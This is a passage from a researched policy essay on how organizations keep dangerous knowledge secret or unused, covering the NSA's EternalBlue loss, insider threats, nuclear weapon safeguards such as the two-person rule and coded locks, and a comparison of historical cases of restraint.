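|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 33% | about 3 |
| 10.8% | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 55% | about 5 |
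| 20% | Near the top of the range of Herr and colleagues | 79% | 10 |

An agency that keeps a flaw secret for the average lifetime of such flaws will probably remain its only finder if the chance of someone else finding it is 5.7% a year, but probably not if the chance is 20%.

The 79% figure deserves less trust than the 33% figure because the rate of rediscovery in the public records is not constant. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month after the first report. Researchers use similar tools and follow each other's work, so a flaw that survives the first few months may be much less likely to be rediscovered. However, people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, so Herr and colleagues could not count later discoveries. Their sample also consists of flaws reported to the makers, while Ablon and Bogart's supplier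 had collected flaws suitable for break-ins. The lower rate is probably closer for a spy agency's stock, at least for 2017.

Critics worry most that a foreign agency will find the same flaw and also keep it secret, but neither study measures how often that happens. Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, and Herr and colleagues counted reports to the software's makers. Both estimates are also becoming outdated because AI models are measurably speeding up the discovery of flaws, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

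### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

Rediscovery rates do not cover theft, which is how the NSA lost control of its best-known flaw. EternalBlue was the agency's tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, that it produced a great deal of intelligence, and that some staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. If they were right about the dates, the agency was using the tool by early 2012. According to Daniel, the NSA was then reviewing its flaws alone, so it probably made the first decision to keep this one secret by itself.

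Someone copied a large set of NSA tools, and the public still does not know who did it or how. The Shadow Brokers began publishing some of them in August 2016, and in January 2017 they advertised a collection of tools for Windows. The NSA warned Microsoft early that year. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher found a way to stop it. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide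 cost vary widely, but $4 billion is commonly quoted. In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, though NotPetya could also spread in other ways.

This was mainly a failure to keep EternalBlue secure, since the NSA never chose to release it. The warning to Microsoft did help, because a fix existed 59 days before WannaCry, but many organizations hadn't installed it. Earlier disclosure still seems likely to have made a difference, though an agency could cite those missed updates to argue otherwise. A fix released in 2012 would have had five years to reach people's computers, and most of them would have had it by 2017.

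Using a flaw can also reveal it to others. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group that American prosecutors have linked to China was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

The leak allows one small check on the rediscovery rates. Herr and colleagues note that others had already found one of five serious flaws in it, or 20%. They warn against reading much into that figure, since nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock the five represent.

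### The argument over keeping any flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, defended keeping some flaws as a way to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Spies and terrorists use commercial phones and computers, and an agency that disclosed every flaw would lose access to many of these devices. Rival governments could still keep their flaws secret. Disclosing a flaw may also help a target work out that someone had been inside its systems.

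Some former insiders think the government already discloses enough flaws. Civil liberties groups have asked it to review every flaw individually, publish regular reports and disclose everything after a short time. Fortune reported that Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, and Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, called this "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". Disclosing a flaw also protects nobody if the maker no longer supports the product and will not fix it, and the agency loses a source of intelligence. According to an article in Lawfare, disclosure does net harm in such cases, though the benefits of a fix usually far outweigh the loss to spying.

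Critics mostly accept that agencies will keep some flaws, but object that outsiders can check so little. Kenway and Garcia argue in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2021) that the process lacks accountability, transparency and public trust. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public cannot see how often the agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them. Others want companies represented on the board and shorter limits on how long an agency can keep a flaw, according to an essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military.

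The agencies' case for keeping a few flaws is reasonable, but it was stronger before 2017. It depends on their being able to keep the flaws secret, and the NSA, which is probably better at this than most, lost some of its most dangerous tools. A modest rediscovery rate doesn't help much if one theft can release many flaws at once. This is a reason to keep few flaws and to tell the software's maker as soon as an agency suspects a theft. The yearly review is too slow for that, and the charter's faster review starts only when an agency learns that somebody is already exploiting the flaw.

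### A second route into the government

The charter is policy rather than law, so any administration can change it but must tell the congressional intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), he and Daniel argued that the government must change the process because it will soon have far more flaws to deal with.

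Many of those flaws may now reach the government by another route. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, led to a federal clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, which opened in July. The Treasury-led clearinghouse is supposed to check reports of flaws and coordinate the fixes. Its partners include the NSA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Schlangen (2026), in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, found no rule in the order or in an August government fact sheet about who may delay telling a software maker about a flaw.

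Schlangen wants Congress to require the clearinghouse to record where each flaw came from and, by default, to tell the software's maker immediately. An agency that wanted a delay would have to take the case to the VEP. Without such a rule, a company that reported a flaw to get it fixed would have no public assurance that an intelligence agency couldn't delay the fix while using the flaw.

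## What stops insiders from using or leaking what an organization holds?

An organization that holds something dangerous has to worry that outsiders will steal it, that insiders will leak it, and that the people in charge will use it unwisely or without authorization. Whoever copied the NSA's hacking tools, for example, may have broken in from outside or worked there. Guards can stop a thief but not an employee with a pass, and neither guards nor background checks affect whether a director uses the tools wisely.

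The United States has relied on five main controls, most of which it developed or refined for nuclear weapons.

| Control | Theft by outsiders | Leaks or theft by insiders | Unauthorized or unwise use by those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalization | A thief who gets into one office finds only part of the secret | One person can give away only part of it | No protection, and fewer people know enough to object |
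| Personnel screening | Makes it harder to plant a spy | Removes some risky employees | Little protection |
| Civilian custody | Little protection | Little protection | Officers need another body to hand over the weapon |
| Two-person rule | Little protection | An insider needs an accomplice | Stops a lone officer, but not a valid order |
| Permissive action links (coded locks) | A stolen weapon is hard to set off | The same | Stops anyone without the code |

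Most secrecy rules compartmentalize information or screen the people who handle it, so they deal with theft and leaks. An official who passes every check and never leaks a secret can still make a terrible decision about how to use it.

### Compartmentalization and the atomic spies

General Groves could compartmentalize the Manhattan Project because most of its workers did not need to know what they were making. Goldberg points out that scientists were only one part of a huge undertaking. According to the Nuclear Museum, each worker's badge showed a clearance level that usually depended on the job, and construction workers and junior engineers generally had among the lowest levels.

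Security measures did not stop people on the American atomic bomb project from talking during World War II. The project's official history counts more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The number is high partly because security staff were looking hard for leaks.

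Compartmentalization could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described a visit to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Most of the staff didn't know what the uranium was for or that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, and they were storing it in ways that might have started one. The Army was reluctant to tell them, but they could make the plant safe only after Feynman explained how neutrons behave.

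A memo in *Documents from Restricted Data* sets out Oppenheimer's compromise between secrecy and open discussion, which let the scientists at Los Alamos talk to each other. This helped the work, but two of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spies. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, worked on the theory of implosion. Hall, hired at 18, did experiments on it. Both described the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

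Stricter compartments would have helped only a little, because much of what the two men passed on was knowledge they needed for their jobs. Fuchs had also worked on uranium enrichment in New York before he moved to Los Alamos, so he carried secrets from one compartment to another.

American codebreakers eventually exposed Fuchs and Hall by reading wartime Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Hall was never charged, and the public learned about him only in the mid-1990s. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, since one very young man who judged that sharing the secret would make the world safer could overrule the hundreds of scientists who kept it.

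### What screening misses

The FBI's background checks for the Manhattan Project could take several weeks. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, had been a Communist in Germany, but the British vouched for him and the Americans accepted their word. Better checks might have caught him.

Screening would have found nothing on other insiders when they were hired. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, describes Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 after many years as a trusted employee there. Monitoring people after they are hired can also fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

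Sagan told the Stanford News Service in *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that betrayal is unlikely on any given day but very likely over time. Suppose 1,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying the organization in a given year. The chance of at least one betrayal is then about 10% in the first year (1 − 0.9999^1,000) and about 86% over twenty years. These rates are invented, but they show why even very good screening cannot be enough for a large staff keeping a secret for decades.

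Classifying too much information can make vetting less thorough. Sagan argues that governments tend to respond to a leak by classifying more, which means that more people need security clearances and investigators have less time for each person. About 5.1 million Americans held clearances in 2014.

Colleagues often notice that something is wrong. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the culprits had already worried supervisors or coworkers, but the organizations did nothing. People may keep quiet out of friendship or to avoid paperwork, and in organizations that pride themselves on a carefully chosen staff, they may struggle to believe that a colleague is dangerous. Casinos, by contrast, assume that some employees will steal. Guards steal too, and in one database they committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

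### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's defensive research institute at Fort Detrick. Ivins died in July 2008 after an overdose, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

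The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Investigators had traced them to a flask at Ivins's institute because both contained the same unusual genetic variants. The reviewers agreed that the genetic results were consistent with that origin but thought the Justice Department had overstated them. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not studied this possibility rigorously. Laboratories had also received imprecise instructions for preparing the samples used in the comparison. If the spores descended from the flask, somebody must have grown them at least once more before mailing them.

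The reviewers did not assess the rest of the criminal case and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. The Associated Press (2011) noted that they had not contradicted the FBI's conclusion.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, secrecy rules were largely irrelevant, because he was not a spy and had permission to work with anthrax. Bunn and Sagan doubt that he meant to kill anyone. They think his main motive was to renew interest in the anthrax threat, which would have raised the standing of his vaccine work and perhaps his income from patents. A check for foreign loyalties or terrorist sympathies would not have found that motive.

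The case also shows a drawback of Nixon's exception for defensive research. Someone has to grow dangerous bacteria to test a vaccine, and that person then has the material and the skill to misuse it. The reviewers could not say how much skill the letters had required, and thought the preparation might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months.

### From civilian custody to coded locks

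None of this would stop a commander with a bomb from deciding to drop it. The Atomic Energy Commission took custody of the weapons in January 1947, which was supposed to prevent that. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control over nuclear weapons, calls this "assertive control".

The arrangement lasted only a few years. On 6 April 1951, President Truman told the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, that Chinese and Soviet forces were massing near Korea and that the Air Force needed atomic bombs at hand. He ordered a small number of complete weapons sent to Guam. That order ended exclusive civilian control, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. *NSC Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, reproduces the terms Truman accepted in September 1952. They gave the military custody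 of all bombs kept abroad and any it needed at home. The President kept the authority to order their use.

By 1956 the civilian custodians of nuclear weapons had little say over releasing them. Under an agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, a custodian had to hand over every finished weapon immediately if a local commander presented a signed certificate, with the right code word, stating that a superior had declared a "Defense Emergency". The custodian could check the code word but could not ask whether the emergency was real. Today, according to the Department of Defense, the military has custody of a weapon for most of its life, while a civilian agency designs, builds and dismantles it.

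Presidents, acting within the rules, gave up civilian custody of nuclear weapons because it was slow. Feaver calls the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma" because politicians wanted weapons that would always work at a moment's notice and never go off by accident or without permission. Safeguards against unauthorized use can also delay authorized use.

Permissive action links were an attempt to get around this dilemma. They are coded locks built into the weapons so that soldiers can hold a bomb without being able to set it off. Bellovin (2004) explains that the original worry was America's allies. By the early 1960s, American weapons were at bases across Europe, some mounted on allied aircraft. Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. Officials replaced their original, more restrictive-sounding name to make the idea easier for the armed forces to accept.

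Some early weapon locks had a single four-digit code, which allows only 10,000 combinations. Later ones are supposed to be almost impossible to bypass.

A coded lock restrains insiders only if the people who manage the code do so properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years to avoid slowing the crews down. The Air Force denied this, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. The Navy's submarine missiles had no coded locks throughout the Cold War because a crew might lose contact with Washington when it needed the code.

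### Two people at a time

The two-person rule is meant to prevent one individual from tampering with or launching a nuclear weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-104* requires at least two people who have passed reliability screening and who know the task well enough to spot a mistake or an unauthorized step. It is a violation for someone to be alone in a restricted area with the opportunity to do damage, even if they do none. Emergencies are exempt, but war exercises don't qualify, according to *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* on the website The President and the Bomb. In missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn, as *Two-man rule* explains on the same website.

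The Department of Defense also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority. This form of compartmentalization separates knowledge of how to defeat the safeguards from access to the weapons, to prevent misuse rather than leaks.

If one employee in a thousand would be willing to steal, and employees' choices are independent, two chosen at random would both be willing only one time in a million. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland targeted a bank vault that only two managers together could open. They took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them steal £26 million. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes. In 1998, one such group tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched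 uranium, possibly enough for a bomb, from a Russian weapons facility. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

Locks and pairs of officers don't protect against an unwise order from someone entitled to give it. The officers check that the order is genuine, and the code that opens the locks comes with it. An American president doesn't need anyone else's consent to order a nuclear strike.

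### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

Sagan has argued since *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding another safeguard after a failure can backfire. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complicated system whose parts depend closely on each other, a small fault can spread in ways nobody foresaw, faster than the operators can respond. Every new safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, describes it as a hidden history of close calls with American nuclear weapons, which Sagan found in formerly classified files. For decades, secrecy had kept outsiders from learning how often the safeguards failed.

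In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan applied the argument to the rush to hire more guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes his three reasons why more guards might mean less security:

- The extra safeguards may all fail together. A new guard could also turn out to be the thief.
- People become less careful when they expect someone else to catch the mistake. More than a hundred people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down.
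- People take more risks when they feel protected.

Norman adds that conscientious employees will get around any rule that stops them from doing their work, for example by propping open a locked door.

The 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger combined two of these problems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that managers were partly relying on a backup seal when they approved the launch in cold weather. The main seal's failure caused the backup to fail too.

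Secrecy can make such errors harder to see by keeping warnings apart. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombers, and an FBI-led team in San Diego had seen his emails to a terrorist suspect. Another team, in Washington, was responsible for the case, but each team thought the other was watching his messages, and neither was. An official in Washington read Hasan's favourable performance reviews, decided that the emails were research, and did not tell Hasan's Army superiors.

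Bunn accepted that Sagan's effects were real but questioned their size. His reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), starts from Sagan's example, in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards independently has a chance e of stopping the attack, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)^n. The table compares Sagan's assumption with two of Bunn's, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion.

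| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% of current effectiveness | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, even a third guard does slight harm and six guards are useless, whereas adding guards keeps helping under Bunn's milder assumption. No public data show which assumption is closer to the truth, though it is hard to believe that six guards are worse than one. Bunn wanted to settle the question with mock attacks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) found support for two of Sagan's three effects, but it used a computer simulation that depends on similar guesses. Bunn also says that a small team may not have enough people for a two-person rule.

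### The reply from high-reliability scholars

A group at Berkeley led by the political scientist Todd La Porte had started from the opposite observation, that some organizations that do dangerous work fail much less often than theory predicts. They studied air traffic control, a power company and two aircraft carriers. In Sagan's summary, which *High reliability organizations* (2019) reproduces, these scholars believe that good design can make an organization more rational than the people in it. Such an organization has leaders who put safety first, independent backups, and rules that let the people closest to a problem act without waiting for permission. It also trains constantly and learns from near misses.

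Sagan presented this as an optimistic theory that competed with Perrow's pessimistic one. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reports La Porte's reply that the two did not compete and that his Berkeley group was following up on Perrow's work. Perrow disagreed, and suspected the group of growing too close to the people it studied. The group had chosen its organizations because they performed well, so its studies cannot show that other organizations with the same habits would do equally well.

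Leveson and colleagues criticize both camps. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, which counts against Perrow's argument. But air traffic control is safe partly because its designers left plenty of space between aircraft, so it isn't the kind of tightly connected system Perrow wrote about. They add that the near misses Sagan described could be evidence of either good luck or effective defences. Sagan allowed for some of both. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016), he wrote that the military had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected.

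The Berkeley group's findings probably apply better to accidents than to leaks or misuse. Air traffic controllers see small errors every day and can discuss them openly, whereas betrayals are rare and the people who commit them study the safeguards to beat them. Bunn and Sagan note that nuclear operators routinely share accident reports through international bodies but have nothing comparable for security failures. Security tests can also mislead. At the Y-12 plant, which stores weapons uranium, a contractor's managers told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses.

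Leveson and colleagues argue that backups are among the least effective ways to make a system safe, and that removing the hazard usually works better and costs less. Sagan gives nuclear states similar advice in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. He recommends small arsenals, with the parts of the weapons stored away from the missiles and aircraft and civilians in control of the warheads. The United States had something close to this arrangement in 1950.

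## What separates the cases that held from those that did not?

Safeguards help an organization stick to a decision to hold something back, but they don't explain why some of those decisions lasted for decades and others for weeks. The table below compares fifteen cases. Its value ratings are rough judgements of how much using the knowledge was worth to the holder at the time.

| Case | Held back from | Value of use to the holder | Independent holders | Who could check | How long it lasted | What ended it |
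|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission neutron counts, 1939 | Germany | Unknown | Two laboratories | Nobody | About three weeks | Joliot published |
| Fission results, 1940 | Germany and other countries | Very high; the holders built a bomb | Laboratories in a few countries | Journal editors and Breit's subcommittee | About five years | The end of the war |
| Atomic bombs in war, 1945 | Any enemy | High | Ten states over time | Anyone | Since August 1945 | Nothing so far |
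| Civilian custody of atomic bombs, 1947 | American armed forces | High | One government | The Atomic Energy Commission | About four years | Presidential orders |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | The country's own forces | Low | At least two states | Nobody outside the government | Since 1969, except for the CIA's toxin | Nothing so far |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1972 | The country's own forces, on paper | High to their sponsors | At least two states | Nobody | Not at all | Leaders approved an expansion before signing the treaty |
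| South African atomic bombs, 1989 | The country's own forces | Low by then | Several states | The IAEA, from 1991 | Since 1989 | Nothing so far |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The researchers themselves | High | A few laboratories | Nobody | Seven months | Containment rules |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | The researchers themselves | High | At least two groups | Funders, in part | A year, longer with American funding | Researchers resumed under new conditions |
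| Risky virus research, 2014 | Holders of federal grants | High | 21 projects | NIH | Three years | A new review process |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Everybody | Low so far | None yet | Funders, in part | Two years | Nothing so far |
| Public-key encryption, 1970 | Everybody but close allies | Low at first | One agency | Nobody | Six years | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Other cipher designers | High | IBM and the NSA | Nobody | Sixteen years | Rediscovery |
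| EternalBlue, by 2012 | Microsoft | High; the NSA used it | At least one agency | Other agencies, in principle | More than five years | Theft |
| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | Possible attackers | None until better computers exist | One company | Anyone, through a published proof | 63 days | Rediscovery |

All six secrets in the table are out. Outsiders rediscovered three of them, a thief took one, and Joliot published another before everyone had agreed to keep it secret. Only the physicists of 1940 kept theirs out of print until they chose to release it. The four cases still in force are all decisions not to use or make something. Unlike a secret, such a decision can survive someone else's discovery, since a government can go without germ weapons however many people know how to make them.

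### Research on technologies that people left alone

Maas argues in his essay for Verfassungsblog that people underestimate how often organizations leave dangerous knowledge unused. People remember new weapons and failed treaties better than devices that nobody built. Those who do learn of such a device tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if they had seen any chance of success. Maas thinks his list is probably too short, because it includes only cases with public records.

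Some motives recur in Maas's examples. Risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, treaties stopped Vietnam-era weather control programmes, and conflicts of interest among the state elite ended French hovertrains. Maas sees real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases.

Some delays in technology were not restraint. Weavers had worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, but nobody had been holding it back. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned the mills.

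AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because it would harm others. A general who rejects a weapon because it works badly does not count. Jeffrey Heninger has written three case studies for the project.

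The first is about geoengineering, specifically spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, though the net gain for a single large country would be about $10 billion a year. Scientists long treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. The prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, and environmental groups fought individual experiments. Governments were unwilling to go ahead without experiments, so opponents could block the technology by blocking the research. The estimates assume that the side effects would be fairly small, which the experiments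 would have helped test.

His study of nuclear power, a second *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) from AI Impacts, compares countries. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, while Italy voted to abandon them after the Chernobyl disaster. In the United States, safety rules made new plants extremely expensive. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Heninger supposes that a fifth of this could come from nuclear plants instead of coal, and that under different rules nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal:

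0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. But replacing natural gas would save almost no money and prevent only about 2,000 deaths, and by 2022 gas supplied twice as much American electricity as coal. The German figures depend less on guesswork. Closing about half of Germany's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The gain from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion.

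The third case is human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first Covid-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from not running them at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Korzekwa gives a vaguer estimate of many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars.

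Korzekwa's main lesson is that social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might have lost its reputation and perhaps its business. Scientists have the most influence while a field is still small. Restricting a technology's use also slows its development, because engineers learn to build things cheaply by building many of them. The public blames regulators for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something useful, so regulators tend to be cautious.

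His biggest doubt is about who would have collected the gains. Ending a pandemic sooner is worth an enormous amount to the world, but a vaccine maker would have received little of it. He cannot tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The difference matters because a benefit is much easier to resist when most of it would go to other people.

### Four explanations

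Most of the lasting cases in the table involved something of little value to its holders. South Africa's army had little use for its bombs, and no business depends on mirror bacteria. According to the Nixon Foundation, which is not a neutral source, the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, found the same pattern in arms control attempts since ancient times. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and usually give more weight to its value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas but far more effective, and the nuclear powers have kept them.

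Having a substitute explains less of the difference. The United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on when it gave up germ weapons, but the Soviet Union had them too and expanded its germ programme anyway. Substitutes seem to help most when they do nearly the same job. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the ban on permanently blinding lasers allows "dazzlers", which blind a soldier only for a short time. At Asilomar, biologists replaced their moratorium with safer ways to do most of the same experiments.

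Whether a secret lasts depends more on how many capable people are looking for the same thing than on how many already hold it. Two laboratories could not keep the neutron count secret in 1939, and Google was the only holder of its circuits for just two months. Dangerous knowledge can still go unused when more parties hold it. Ten states have had nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since 1945 (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). An agreement not to use something depends on how many parties have to consent, and the superpowers could sign complicated missile treaties partly because there were only two of them.

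Outside checking has the best systematic evidence behind it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to cover every technology that modern states have used to arm themselves, 24 in all. For each one, they asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widespread it is in the military and the economy. If the two uses look alike, other states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is widespread, those inspections expose too many unrelated secrets. They call the combination a "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no way to verify compliance.

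A weapon can become easier to tell apart from civilian technology, as missiles did. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted extensive inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and looked quite different from space launchers. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

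Vaynman and Volpe mostly explain why states can reach an agreement, not why they keep it. The 1974 moratorium and Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons largely held without outside inspectors. Checking probably matters most when the holder still wants what it has promised to give up, as the Soviet Union did.

Detecting a violation also does little good if the people who notice it keep quiet. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, the result of a project that broke his country's rules. According to Vermeer, other researchers had known about the project and did not stop it. Public pressure may help in such cases. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) compares algorithms that faced calls for their withdrawal and identifies public awareness, visible criticism and regulation as among the factors that most affected whether organizations abandoned them.

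### Do organizations give up only what they hardly want?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the lasting cases prove very little, because South Africa and the United States gave up weapons their armed forces could easily do without. On this view, their restraint gives no reason to expect restraint from an organization that would lose a great deal by it.

Poison gas is a good counterexample, because it is useful in battle. Even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most states have nevertheless refrained from using it. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the suffering gas causes and the fear that an enemy would respond in kind. Nazi Germany killed with gas on a huge scale, but never used it against a power that could retaliate. Fear of retaliation is probably also a major reason nuclear weapons have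 gone unused for so long.

Gas and nuclear weapons are real exceptions to the theory that restraint holds when using a weapon has little value, if value means what its use would be worth if nobody responded. The sceptic can reply that using these weapons had little value after all, because firing a nuclear missile at a country that will fire back isn't worth much. This objection has some merit, but the narrower definition is more useful. If value includes retaliation, punishment and disgrace, every case of restraint becomes a case of low value, and no evidence could count against the theory.

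Scientists have stopped work they cared about. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter put off some of the most exciting experiments in their field, flu researchers paused their experiments for a year, and Kate Adamala abandoned her mirror cell. Germany also closed reactors that were saving it billions of dollars a year.

Organizations do sometimes refrain from using capabilities they want, but in these cases they mostly did so for a limited time, under threat of retaliation, or because a government made them. The table contains no clear example of an organization that voluntarily and permanently gave up a capability it still badly wanted when nobody could check on it or retaliate. The sceptic is therefore mostly right about voluntary renunciation. But an organization can come to want a capability less, as happened in South Africa once the threat of invasion faded.

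### What the evidence cannot show

Historians can study only the secrets that came out. Suppose governments kept a hundred secrets and ninety of them never became public. Historians would see only the other ten and might conclude that secrecy always fails. Renunciation can look more successful than it was, because a government that cheats and never gets caught looks the same as one that kept its promise. The Soviet programme and the CIA's toxin could easily have stayed hidden for longer. Secrecy has therefore probably worked better than the table suggests, and renunciation somewhat worse.

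Researchers also choose cases after knowing how they turned out. AI Impacts finds its examples by brainstorming, asking around and picking promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn whether restraint is possible, but it can't show how common restraint is. The fifteen cases in the table have the same problem. Vaynman and Volpe avoid much of this problem by studying a whole category, but they cover only arms.

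Even for well-documented cases, researchers disagree about what counts as success. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. In one, Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best but probably helped later censorship. Toby Ord was more sceptical about secrecy because Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Researchers also disagree about anti-satellite weapons. Scharre and Lamberth list them as an example of unspoken restraint between the superpowers, while Vaynman and Volpe describe an arms race that negotiators failed to stop.

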